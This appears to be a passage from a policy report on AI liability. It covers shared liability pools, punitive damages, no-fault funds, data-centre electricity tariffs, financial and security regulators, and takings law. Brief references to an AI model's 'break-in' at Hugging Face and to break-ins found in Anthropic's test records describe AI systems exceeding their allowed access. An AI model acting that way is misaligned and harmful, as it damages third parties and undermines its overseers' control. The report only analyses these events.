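Friedman proposes *shared residual liability* for the companies that develop the most advanced AI. If one of them causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest. The proposal follows the American system of insurance guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay the policyholders of a failed insurer. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, which a formula could estimate from its compute, model size and AI revenue.

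Suppose company A causes a $60 billion loss and can pay $10 billion. Three other companies, B, C and D, must cover the remaining $50 billion, and the formula sets their shares at 40, 35 and 25 per cent. The first column of figures shows what each of them owes. Each of the other two columns shows what they would owe with one assumption changed.

| Company | Owed under the formula | If D can pay only $5 billion | If B's weight is halved for good safety |
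|---|---|---|---|
| B | $20.0 billion | $24.0 billion | $12.5 billion |
| C | $17.5 billion | $21.0 billion | $21.9 billion |
| D | $12.5 billion | $5.0 billion | $15.6 billion |

Friedman expects the threat of such bills to make companies watch one another. They might share safety tools, agree on outside audits or set up a joint insurer that gives safer members better terms. This could help because the companies' engineers understand the technology better than regulators do.

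A might take more risks if its rivals pay for the consequences. Friedman's main answer is to make A use up everything it has before the others pay anything. A's shareholders would then lose as much as they do now, but A's incentives would be no better. It would still pay at most $10 billion, so the $20 million safeguard in the earlier example would still not be worth buying. Any improvement would have to come from pressure by B, C and D.

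That pressure may be weak, because competitors cannot easily see each other's unreleased models and A has little reason to reveal its own. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from competition law so that companies can make safety agreements. The exemption would need to be narrow, because an agreement among a few dominant companies to slow one another down could also keep out newcomers and raise prices.

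Friedman also worries that bankruptcy could destroy a company close to an important safety discovery, or hand its staff and technology to less careful owners. The alternatives include making the others pay once damages pass a fixed amount, and treating their payments as loans to A. PG&E's case suggests a simpler solution, in which a court or regulator wipes out shareholders, replaces managers and keeps the business running. Making A exhaust its resources therefore need not close its laboratory.

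### Is compute a fair measure of riskiness?

Compute is an attractive basis for dividing the bill among companies because it is easy to count and has some connection to danger. But a formula that counted every chip would also charge Meta and Google for the many chips they use only to select posts and advertisements.

A more serious flaw is that compute reflects a company's size but not its conduct. A compute formula charges B more than C even if B spends heavily on safety and C spends nothing. The last column of the table shows one correction, in which a good report from an auditor halves B's weight. This cuts B's bill by $7.5 billion and raises C's and D's. But if the chance of such a bill is 1 in 1,000 each year, B's expected saving is only $7.5 million a year, which would not pay for much safety research.

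The formula would have to change again if the law applied to compute operators. For harmful use, it could count the capacity available for large AI jobs and give credit for sound customer checks and records. For service failures, it should count the essential services that depend on the operator. A single formula would probably measure neither risk well, so separate pools seem better.

### When one event weakens every contributor

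A shared scheme works best when the other members can still pay after one member's accident. Nuclear owners could probably still sell electricity after an accident at another owner's plant, unless the government closed every reactor of the same design. AI companies depend more on one another financially. If Anthropic caused a catastrophe, Amazon could lose both its investment in the company and a major tenant just as it had to pay its share of the damages.

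The same cause might also affect all of them. B, C and D would face claims of their own if a flaw in widely used software let attackers take over several clouds at once. A government might suspend every advanced model while it investigated, which would cut off the revenue meant to pay the victims. If B, C and D could then raise only $20 billion between them, A's victims would be left with $30 billion in unpaid losses.

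Collecting money in advance helps, provided the fund does not invest it in technology shares. Spreading payments over time also helps. B, C and D could together pay $5 billion a year for ten years more easily than $50 billion at once. Victims cannot wait that long, so the government would have to advance the money and recover it from the companies.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes that courts award *punitive damages*, an amount beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been far worse. The added amount would reflect the uninsurable risk the company took, and the company would pay it before a catastrophe left it unable to pay.

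In the running example, A avoids paying $50 billion of the $60 billion loss. If there were 100 near misses for every catastrophe, a court could make up the difference by adding $500 million to the damages for each near miss. If there were only two, it would have to add $25 billion each time, which would bankrupt A. Weil acknowledges this limit and says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve advanced models before release.

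The calculation would be hard in a case like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, where the direct harm was modest. A court would have to estimate how likely the same failure was to cause a disaster elsewhere, and how large it would have been. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional, so a court could not easily award $500 million for a small loss. A fine set by statute might avoid that rule, and the money could go into a fund for future victims instead of giving Hugging Face a windfall.

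Large penalties could lead companies to stop looking for near misses. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own test records, and a company that expected a $500 million penalty might never run such a search. The penalty should therefore be much lower for a company that promptly reports an incident and much higher for one that conceals it.

### Compensation without proving fault

Punitive damages are meant to deter, and they don't help the victims of a later catastrophe unless the money is saved for them. A *no-fault fund* is better at compensating victims but weaker as a deterrent, because it pays anyone who suffered a covered harm, whether or not anyone was careless. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, points to the American vaccine injury programme, an industry-funded scheme that has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s.

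Such a fund would help when the source of an attack is unclear. Hugging Face did not at first know whose model had attacked it, and a small business in its place might have waited years for a court to decide. But a fund needs a list of covered harms and a scale of payments, and Haykel notes that there is little data for setting contributions. If membership were voluntary, the safest companies might leave to avoid subsidising the rest. Members might also take less care, because the fund would pay for their mistakes.

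The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund deals with the last problem by paying victims when the polluter cannot or will not, and then trying to recover the money from the polluter. If an outage disabled an emergency line, a similar fund for compute could pay injured people within weeks and sue the cloud provider afterwards. It should probably cover only death, injury and the loss of essential services at first, since paying millions of people for a few lost hours would quickly drain it.

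### Do caps and state backstops subsidise danger?

Critics of Price-Anderson call its liability cap an unjustified subsidy because nuclear companies do not have to insure against the worst accidents. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely those accidents are, which nobody knows well. If each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing $90 billion of damage, about $73.7 billion of that damage would be above the cap. The uncovered harm would then average $737,000 per reactor per year, compared with the average insurance premium of $1.1 million. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the uncovered harm would average $7.37 million.

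Supporters reply that victims would otherwise go unpaid. If the reactor's owner could raise only $5 billion on its own, the scheme's $16.3 billion would leave victims much better off. If the owner could raise $20 billion, victims would be worse off and the owner would escape most of the cost. The cap therefore serves the public worse the more an owner could pay, which matters for compute because some operators are among the richest companies in the world.

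Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, see another use for a cap, as a reward for AI developers that volunteer for strict safety certification. They cite Price-Anderson as evidence that this can work. But a reactor needs a licence whether or not its owner wants the cap, so the nuclear scheme is weak evidence about voluntary standards. California's safety certificate is a better test of the idea, and the Eaton Fire is a discouraging result. Weil rejects a cap for AI, saying it makes sense only if the main aim is compensation. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, Weil argues, but no comparable rules exist for advanced AI.

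Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, raises a similar objection to a state backstop. Governments sometimes act as the insurer of last resort for nuclear accidents, but Tran questions whether public money should underwrite a private technology that does not clearly provide a public good. However, a government that refuses to promise help may still be unable to withhold it. Japan's law put no limit on the nuclear operator's liability, and the state still had to intervene. If companies expect a rescue anyway, they get the subsidy without paying a fee or accepting conditions.

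A legislature can compensate victims and still avoid most of the subsidy if it caps what other companies in the industry contribute but not what the company at fault owes. The company at fault and its parent should owe the full amount until their shareholders have lost everything. The other companies need a cap because they did not cause the harm and could not have prevented it. The state would advance any compensation victims were still owed, recover it from the industry over several years, and charge operators an annual fee for this guarantee.

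In the $60 billion example, A would pay its $10 billion first. If the law capped the contributions of B, C and D at $10 billion each, they would provide $30 billion over time, and the state would cover the last $20 billion until later levies repaid it. The industry could perhaps absorb that, but it could not repay a loss like the pandemic's $16 trillion. Only the duties that apply before a disaster can protect the public from a loss of that size.

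## Coordinating regulators across electricity, finance, security and AI

Regulators already oversee parts of the compute business, but each covers only what affects its own field. State utility commissions control the terms on which electricity companies serve data centres. Financial regulators in the EU and Britain supervise cloud providers because banks depend on them. US security agencies exchange threat information with providers, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of AI chips. AI laws such as California's SB 53 mostly bind developers. A serious failure at one large data centre could concern all of these regulators at once.

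### Who pays to connect a data centre

Utility commissions set electricity companies' prices, approve their investments and write the rules they work under. They have no direct authority over data centres, but *The Hidden Regulators*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, lists five kinds of indirect authority: rulemaking, rate setting, permitting, planning and advising. For example, a commission that rejects a new power line may prevent a data centre from opening.

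Suppose an operator asks for 500 megawatts for a data centre. The electricity company may need to build a substation and new lines, whose cost it normally recovers from its customers over decades. That arrangement fails if the data centre never opens or uses much less power than requested. The risk is considerable, because utilities may never supply power to most of the projects now asking for a connection, according to RTO Insider.

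Commissions can protect other customers with a *large-load tariff*, special terms for very big users. It may include a minimum monthly payment, a long contract, a deposit and a fee for leaving early. In July 2025 Ohio's commission ordered new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they request, for up to 12 years.

In the 500-megawatt example, suppose the new equipment costs $60 million a year, or $120,000 per megawatt, and 1.2 million households pay whatever the data centre doesn't. The data centre ends up using only 200 megawatts.

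| Terms | Data centre pays each year | Households pay each year | Per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for the power it uses | $24 million | $36 million | $30.00 |
| Minimum payment of 85 per cent | $51 million | $9 million | $7.50 |

The minimum payment protects households only while the operator is solvent. If the operator went bankrupt, a deposit worth two years of payments would provide $102 million, but the utility might need 20 years to recover the cost of the equipment.

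Martucci (2026) reports in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* that large-load tariffs are spreading, but public opposition to data centres, shifting state policies and the way utilities make money complicate them. Utilities earn a return on what they build, so they have little reason to doubt a customer's demand forecast if the commission will let them recover the cost from other customers. Ari Peskoe and Eliza Martin of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative examined 40 regulatory proceedings and found that data centre costs were being added to other customers' bills, according to E&E News' *Utility customers already subsidizing data center boom*.

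A state's tariff also can't protect its residents from regional costs. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year. When utilities forecast more demand, PJM buys more capacity and the price tends to rise for all customers. Utility Dive, citing PJM's independent market monitor, reports that data centres accounted for $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the December 2025 auction. About $6.2 billion of that was for data centres not yet built. If they don't open, the remaining customers still have to pay the power plants.

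The problem continued in the next auction. *Market Monitor Report* (2026), by Monitoring Analytics, the company that acts as PJM's market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of that auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centres, and $29.4 billion over four auctions. It proposes that data centres get their capacity through a separate auction. They would then bear the risk of their own forecasts being wrong, especially under the 15-year contracts that BTW Media says the monitor favours. No state commission could impose a separate auction alone, since federal regulators oversee PJM's market.

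### The dispute over household bills

Estimates disagree on whether data centres raise or lower household power prices. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a working paper from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania on 385 data centres and 42 utilities. According to the working paper, data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised household prices by an estimated $1.70 per megawatt-hour, about 4 per cent of the total rise. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $1.70 more a month. Industrial prices rose by $5.40 per megawatt-hour.

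The paper found no discernible increase from the big technology companies' own sites, but it did find one from colocation centres, which rent space to other businesses. One author, Serguei Netessine, was an Amazon Scholar until April 2026, though the team received no research funding from the companies discussed.

An MIT paper estimates that data centres raised US residential electricity rates by 2.1 per cent (EconoTimes, *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%*, 2026). At the July 2026 price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would add about $3.80 to the same household's monthly bill. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) compared neighbourhoods with data centres to others that had similar bills beforehand. It estimated an increase of about $0.90 a month, which was not statistically significant, but cautioned that utility costs can take years to reach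 bills.

By contrast, *Have data centers raised your electric bill* (2026), from the electricity research institute EPRI, finds no evidence that data centres have shifted costs onto households. It finds that costs per unit fall as demand grows, because more customers share the fixed cost of the system. NetChoice, a technology industry group, cites a working paper by EPRI and Watershed researchers in which doubling a state's data centre capacity lowered residential rates by roughly 3.5 per cent. NetChoice uses the paper to defend the White House's "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" of March 2026, an assurance that data centres would not raise household bills.

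These findings conflict less than they seem to. The EPRI and Watershed data cover 2015 to 2024. *The effects of load growth on electricity prices in the United States*, a literature review, notes that average prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024 and outpaced it only in 2025. A new customer can also lower everybody's costs where the grid has spare capacity and raise them where it doesn't. Utility Dive (2026) reports that in PJM, data centres accounted for $10.48 per megawatt-hour of the wholesale price in the first seven months of 2026 through the capacity market alone. If suppliers passed all of that on, it would add $10.48 a month to the bill of the household in the example, several times the national estimates.

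In a study of who paid for new infrastructure, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell estimate that data centres' growth led to $8.25 billion of grid costs in 2025 and that data centres paid 38 per cent of it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). Residents paid most of the rest, with lower-income and rural households paying a disproportionate share, as CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports. This is a good argument for large-load tariffs, but it has no bearing on whether an operator should check its tenants or test its backups.

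### How financial regulators reached the cloud

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is the closest existing equivalent to a public-risk regime for compute. It requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. The EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities used these registers to identify critical providers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They considered how important each provider was to the financial system, whether it supported critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. Each provider could respond before the authorities made their final decision.

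The authorities designated 19 companies in November 2025, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and the London Stock Exchange Group. A lead overseer can now demand information from them, investigate, inspect and make recommendations, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), and some failures to cooperate can lead to fines. Recommendations are weaker than orders, but if a provider ignores one, DORA lets national supervisors make banks suspend their use of its services as a last resort. Suspension could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

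In Britain's version, the Treasury designates "critical third parties", which the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly oversee. The first four, designated in July 2026, were the European or British subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The regulators can require these companies to test themselves against disaster scenarios, assess their own compliance and submit to reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

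Designation in Britain covers only the resilience of services to financial firms, and the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that it differs from authorisation. A hospital might benefit if it uses the same database as a bank, but the financial regulators have no mandate to protect it. Banks also remain responsible for managing their suppliers. This makes sense because Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026) reports that third parties caused only about a third of the technology failures in DORA's first annual incident report.

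Neither list includes OpenAI or Anthropic. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials said specialist AI developers would probably meet DORA's criteria in future. Marc Andries, DORA's joint oversight director, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining. Their interest may be sincere, but official supervision could also reassure banks choosing between suppliers.

Banks can also be exposed to cloud companies by lending to them. The rules for critical third parties do little about this, since they concern whether a provider's service keeps running rather than whether it can repay its debts. But financial trouble can also interrupt service, because an operator that runs out of money may cut maintenance or close sites. It may also stop making the minimum payments its electricity tariff requires. The Ohio-style tariff in the earlier example would then fail just as lenders were taking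 losses. A utility commission setting a deposit should therefore know how much the operator has borrowed.

### Cloud computing as a separate security sector

Ramzanali wants the cloud to be a critical infrastructure sector separate from information technology, and notes that cloud outages have grounded flights and halted government services. Each sector has a lead federal agency, a plan and a council through which companies and officials exchange information. With a separate sector, cloud providers would no longer compete for attention with software and hardware makers, and officials responsible for hospitals or banks would have an obvious partner for joint exercises.

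The lead agency could use those exercises to map which services depend on which providers, including indirect links that providers can't see. But the label alone would not let officials inspect a data centre, set a maximum recovery time or decide which services a provider restores first.

It would also change little about incident reporting. A 2022 law required the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, to write a rule making critical infrastructure companies report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The cloud already belongs to a critical sector. The law is aimed at attacks, so an outage caused by a provider's own mistake would probably not count.

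### A six-hour failure

Suppose a cloud provider's campus in Northern Virginia draws 600 megawatts. At 10 am a power line fault makes the voltage dip for a fraction of a second. The campus disconnects from the grid to protect its equipment, as intended, but a control fault stops its generators from taking over. Banks in America, Britain and the EU lose services, several hospitals lose access to patient records, and an AI developer loses its training run and some of its monitoring tools. Everything is working again by 4 pm.

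When 600 megawatts of demand suddenly disappears, the grid operator notices first and has to reduce power plants' output quickly to keep the system stable. PJM could probably manage this easily, since 600 megawatts is only about 0.4 per cent of the 156-gigawatt peak it forecast for summer 2026 (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026, *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*). The danger grows when many sites respond to the same fault. In July 2024, data centres in Northern Virginia disconnected about 1,500 megawatts at once.

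Most of the formal reporting duties concern banks. The British deadline below comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Incident Reporting* (2025). The two deadlines for American banks come from US banking regulators' 2021 rule, and the European one comes from DORA's technical standards.

| Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | British financial regulators and the financial firms affected | As soon as practicable, with updates after any significant change |
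| Cloud provider | Its American bank customers | As soon as possible, if the disruption has lasted or is likely to last four hours |
| EU bank | Its financial supervisor | Four hours after classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it |
| American bank | Its federal regulator | 36 hours after determining that the incident is serious enough to report |
| Hospital | Depends on the state | No general federal deadline for an outage that exposes no patient data |
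| AI developer | California's emergency services office | 15 days for a critical safety incident, but an outage alone would not be one |

An American bank that recognised the problem at 10 am could wait until 10 pm the next day to report it, 30 hours after service returned. A report that late could help a supervisor study what went wrong, but it couldn't help anyone manage the outage. The British rule is better suited to an emergency. It requires a provider's first report to describe the disruption, the services and places affected, the cause if known and the expected recovery time. The provider must send this report to financial firms and their regulators, but it has no equivalent duty to hospitals.

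The utility knows at once that the campus has disconnected, but it has to learn from the provider which services have stopped. The provider doesn't know which hospitals depend on those services. Financial regulators may soon have a list of the affected banks, while the state utility commission may hear nothing until the utility asks it to approve the cost of new equipment. Officials would need to combine all this information to estimate the harm while there was still time to reduce it.

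Somebody then has to decide which services to restore first. Suppose the provider repairs the fault by 1:30 pm, but the grid operator allows the campus to reconnect only in steps of 100 megawatts, half an hour apart, so that a sudden jump in demand doesn't cause a second failure. The last block of machines gets power two and a half hours after the first. No public authority decides the order, so the provider will probably follow its engineers' judgement and its contracts. If it has a list of affected banks but none of affected hospitals, the banks may come first by default.

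A sensible order for restoring services after an outage would start with shared systems, such as logins and networks, because other services can't run without them. Emergency lines and hospital records would come next, then payments. Training runs can wait, since developers save their progress. A developer's monitoring tools are more urgent if its AI agents are still running at another site, and the developer should pause those agents until the tools are back. No current outage rule appears to require that pause.

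Duties can also conflict. Regulators want information from the same engineers who are trying to fix a fault. If somebody suspects an attack, investigators may want the machines left untouched as evidence, while a hospital needs them restarted. A grid operator and a hospital may disagree, both with good reason, about how quickly to reconnect. The law could set the general order of priorities in advance, but someone would still need authority to change it when the facts turn out differently than expected.

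### Three ways to organise the regulators

A legislature could put an existing agency in charge, require the current regulators to act through a joint council, or create a new regulator for compute. The Virginia outage is a useful test of all three options, but they would also have to deal with misuse by a tenant, which may not disrupt electricity or banking.

A lead agency would be the fastest option. If Congress chose CISA, one official could be directing the response by 10:05 am, with authority to collect reports and change the order of restoration. CISA understands cyberattacks but would need advice from grid operators and health officials. It also relies heavily on companies to volunteer information about threats, so it might hesitate to punish them. For harmful use, the Commerce Department would be a more natural choice because it already licenses exports of AI chips and once proposed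 customer checks. Either agency might neglect issues outside its traditional work. Commerce would be especially open to industry pressure because it also promotes American technology exports.

A joint council would bring in more expertise. Britain's financial regulators offer a partial model, since three bodies apply shared rules to the same providers. According to the Bank of England's *PS7/26* (2026), they have also combined three proposed reports on financial firms' own incidents into one and built a single platform for notifications. A council for compute could do the same across more fields. The provider would send one short notice within, say, an hour, covering what had failed, where, and when it expected to recover. The system would pass the notice to the grid operator, health officials, financial regulators and security agencies. A fuller report could wait until after the repair.

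Britain's experience suggests that such a system takes shape slowly. The Bank of England's financial policy committee began monitoring the risk in 2017, and cloud providers specifically in 2018, according to HM Treasury (2024). Parliament passed the necessary law in 2023, the rules took effect in 2025 and the first designations followed in July 2026. Each new designation takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*. All three regulators also work in the same sector, finance. Agreement would be harder among bodies that protect different people, as with the grid operator and the hospital.

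A provider would find it harder to capture a council than a single agency, though it could exploit disagreements among the council's members. The more serious weakness is that a council has only the powers its members already have. If no member may inspect a private training cluster or order tests of a hospital's backup, the council can't either.

A new compute regulator could fill those gaps. It could cover cloud providers and in-house clusters, check records, run recovery drills and issue the cut-off orders that a tribunal would later review. It could build specialist knowledge that a utility commission has no reason to maintain. But it would have to recruit from an industry that pays far more, and many of its inspectors would come from the companies they inspected and expect to return. With only a few large companies to regulate, it would be the easiest of the three designs for industry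 to capture. Funding it through fees on those companies would increase that risk unless the legislature set the fees. Britain's financial regulators face a similar question and are seeking views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing cloud providers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

A new regulator would still need shared reports and an agreed order of restoration, because it would not run the grid or the hospitals. The council is therefore the better place to start for service failures, provided the law names one member to take charge in an emergency. For harmful use, a single agency needs legal powers from the beginning, because a council would take too long to decide whether to cut off an attacker. In the United States, the Commerce Department could do that work at first. A new regulator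 would be worth its cost if Congress also adopted most of the other duties, such as licensing, regular inspections and a compensation fund.

### Supervision across borders

The British and EU banks in the example depend on machines in Virginia, which their regulators can't easily inspect. Both regimes designate mainly local subsidiaries of American cloud companies, but the parent may employ the engineers and own the faulty equipment. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control these designations give European regulators. The subsidiary can pass on questions, but it may have no authority to order a repair.

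British and EU regulators signed a memorandum in January 2026 to coordinate their oversight of these providers, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). The memorandum lets them share information, which should help when the same defect affects London and Frankfurt. But their incident rules still differ. Sims reports that the British regulators declined to adopt DORA's definition of an incident, partly because it is written for financial firms rather than their suppliers. A provider may therefore have to describe one failure in two ways while still trying to fix it.

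American participation would add much more. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 already lets US bank regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks. These regulators could invite British and EU inspectors to observe a recovery drill in Virginia, and each side could accept the results instead of repeating the test. A common incident report would also save time. An agreement could let a regulator in one country ask its counterpart in another to suspend an account within minutes for harmful use, subject to review under the second country's law.

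Governments would be slower to agree on whose services to restore first. A British payment system and a Virginia hospital might need the same machines, and American officials would face pressure to favour the hospital because it is American. If services were ranked by the harm their loss would cause, wherever their users live, the hospital would usually still come first, and Britain could accept the decision more easily. Security agencies may also refuse to tell foreign governments the details of an unrepaired defect, because anyone who obtained those details could use them to attack the provider.

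## The objection from private ownership

A compute operator could accept that its data centres create public risk and still object to utility-style duties. It built them with its own capital, and no government promised it customers or protected it from rivals. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute this year, roughly 2 per cent of US GDP. If a legislature sets their prices, chooses their customers or orders them to sell after they have spent the money, the owners keep the financial risk but lose much of the control that made it worth taking.

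The history of older utilities strengthens the complaint. AT&T owed special duties as a telephone company, but Werbach notes that the government gave it extraordinary protection against competition in return. The electricity magnate Samuel Insull wrote in 1910 that "the obligations of monopoly must be accepted", because the alternative was for cities to take over the business (Phenomenal World, 2026). AWS and CoreWeave have no exclusive territory, so they would take on a utility's duties without the monopoly privileges that older utilities received in exchange.

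One reply is that data centres depend on public powers too. Fortune (2026) reports that electricity companies in states such as Georgia and Pennsylvania have turned to eminent domain, the power to force a sale of land, to build lines for rising demand. But the electricity company gets the land, and it might do the same to supply a new steelworks, which nobody would call a utility. Governments can also use eminent domain against the industry. Nashville's mayor proposed using it to take a site and stop a data centre, which the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Stealing land in data center fight* calls an abuse.

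A better reply is that the bargain of a monopoly in return for public duties explains only some of those duties. A compute operator has no captive customers, so requiring it to build for everyone who wants service would be unfair. Safety duties exist because an activity can harm other people. A chemical plant must control its emissions because they can hurt the neighbours, though it gets no monopoly in return. Even *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), a fierce defence of AI companies' property rights, allows for restrictions on dangerous uses.

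### Grain elevators and milk

The Supreme Court rejected the constitutional version of the bargain argument in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). The owners of a Chicago grain elevator had challenged a state law that capped their storage charges. They had no franchise and had built the elevator before the law existed. The Court upheld the cap and held that the timing made no difference, because the business had always been subject to the state's power to regulate it.

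Owners could still argue that *Munn* covered only a special class of business. Nebbia, a New York shopkeeper, made this argument after selling milk below the state's minimum price of nine cents a quart. He claimed that a state could control prices only if the business was a monopoly, held a public franchise, had to serve everyone, or was something the public might itself run. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), a Supreme Court majority agreed that the milk trade was not a public utility and had no monopoly or franchise, but upheld the minimum price anyway. The Court had earlier allowed price caps on grain elevators in North Dakota, even though about 600 of them stood along a single railway line. Since *Nebbia*, price control has violated due process only if it is arbitrary, discriminatory or plainly irrelevant to a legitimate policy.

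A court would therefore not require proof that AWS has a monopoly before upholding price control. That doesn't make price control fair or wise, and part of the reasoning is circular. The judges thought that anyone who enters a business the state must regulate in the public interest must expect regulation, but that does little to help people predict which businesses those are. The FCC decided in 1971 not to regulate data processing, so someone who built a data centre in 2015 had little reason to expect rules like those for electricity.

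### How low a controlled price can go

*FPC v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944) limits how low regulators can set prices. Hope, a gas company, wanted to earn 8 per cent on assets that it valued at $66 million, or about $5.3 million a year. The Federal Power Commission allowed 6.5 per cent on $33.7 million, or about $2.2 million. The Supreme Court upheld the lower figure, judging it by the overall result rather than the method. Under its test, investors should be able to earn roughly what they would from businesses of similar risk, and the company should be able to stay sound and raise new capital.

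So a regulator could not treat an AI data centre as if it were as safe an investment as a waterworks. But the Constitution does not protect investors from market losses. In 1945 the Supreme Court refused to make California's regulator restore the value that a San Francisco streetcar company had lost to economic change. In *Duquesne Light v. Barasch* (1989), it let Pennsylvania keep the cost of cancelled nuclear plants out of customers' bills. If a new generation of chips made an operator's old ones worthless, the regulator would probably not have to make customers pay for them.

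The Supreme Court warned in *Duquesne* that a state might violate the Constitution if it kept switching methods of setting prices so that investors bore the losses on bad investments but were denied the gains on good ones. That could easily happen with AI chips, whose value swings widely. Suppose an operator pays $1 billion for chips that are equally likely to be worth $1.5 billion, in a shortage, or $400 million, after a better chip appears. Their average value in an open market is $950 million. If the regulator bases prices on the chips' original cost in a shortage and on their market value after a better chip appears, the operator gets $1 billion or $400 million, an average of $700 million. A price-control law would need to fix the method in advance and keep to it.

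### When regulation becomes a taking

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts mostly follow *Penn Central* (1978) for rules that only restrict what owners do with their property. New York City had designated Grand Central Terminal a landmark in 1967, more than fifty years after it opened, and then refused to let the railway company that owned it build a tower on top. The Supreme Court found no taking, even though the company lost a lucrative project, because it could still run the terminal as before and earn a reasonable return.

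Under the test, courts weigh the economic effect on the owner, the interference with investors' reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action. Owners seldom win. In a 1915 case, a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking cut one site's value from $800,000 to $60,000, and the owner received no compensation. The cost of backup capacity or recovery drills would therefore almost certainly not amount to a taking.

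Divestiture is more drastic, but shareholders would normally still own both businesses. In 1935 Congress ordered the break-up of electricity holding companies like those Insull had run, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the law against a company assembled long before it passed. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected TikTok's takings claim against the law that required its Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban. The weak point in the draft cloud bill is its 12-month deadline. If several giant cloud businesses went on sale in the same year, buyers could demand steep discounts, and a court might take the owners' losses more seriously.

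Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, proposes that the government take 50 per cent of major AI companies' stock through what he calls a one-time tax. The Volokh Conspiracy replies that calling it a tax changes nothing when the aim is to transfer control. That seems right on this point, since the government would keep the shares and pay nothing for them.

### Letting other people in

The rule is much stricter when the government gives outsiders a right to enter. A California regulation let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), a Supreme Court majority treated this as a taking in itself, however small the financial harm, because it took away the growers' right to keep people out. The Court distinguished an earlier case about leafleting in a shopping centre because the centre was open to the public and had some 25,000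 visitors a day. A business that is open to the public has a weaker claim against rules on how it treats visitors.

A cloud provider resembles the shopping centre because it invites customers in, so a rule against favouring some of them would probably survive this objection. Meta's in-house clusters are closer to the farms. If Congress ordered Meta to rent them to competitors, Meta could argue that it had lost its right to exclude others. The government would answer that tenants send their software over a network and nobody enters the building. But Meta can't use a chip while it is running a tenant's job, which weakens that answer. The courts have not settled the point.

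Making operators give capacity away would be riskier still. In *Horne* (2015), the Supreme Court found a taking where a federal programme made raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government. A law that reserved a tenth of every operator's chips for free use by university researchers would look similar. Congress could avoid the problem by paying for the capacity, which would cost about $17.5 million a year for 1,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour.

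| Duty | Main cases | Fairly safe | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | *Cedar Point* | As a licence condition that addresses a real safety risk | If inspectors can enter for any purpose, or publish trade secrets |
| Price control | *Nebbia*, *Hope* | If the return matches the risk | If changes of method make investors lose either way |
| Divestiture | *Penn Central* | If shareholders keep the value of both businesses | If the government confiscates shares or forces a fire sale |
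| Forced access | *Cedar Point* | If the operator already rents to the public | If the machines are only for in-house use, or the access is free |

Inspection is the least vulnerable of the four to this objection, and forced access to in-house machines is the most vulnerable. This suits a regime based on public risk, which needs to inspect private clusters far more than it needs Meta to let outside customers use its machines.

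However, the Supreme Court tied the protection for inspections to licences, permits and similar benefits, giving nuclear materials as one example. It repeated that a government can't treat ordinary uses of property as a favour that owners must give up rights to receive. An owner might argue that running computers in their own building is a very ordinary use of property. That argument is convincing for an office server room but much less so for a 100-megawatt cluster, provided the legislature identifies the danger and limits the inspections to it.

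Congress could make a cleaner exchange on federal land, by letting operators build there if they accept its conditions. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes such conditions, including monthly reports, based on Congress's full authority over federal property. The bargain is fair because an operator that disliked the terms could build elsewhere, but the conditions would apply to almost no existing data centres.

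### Warrants, records and trade secrets

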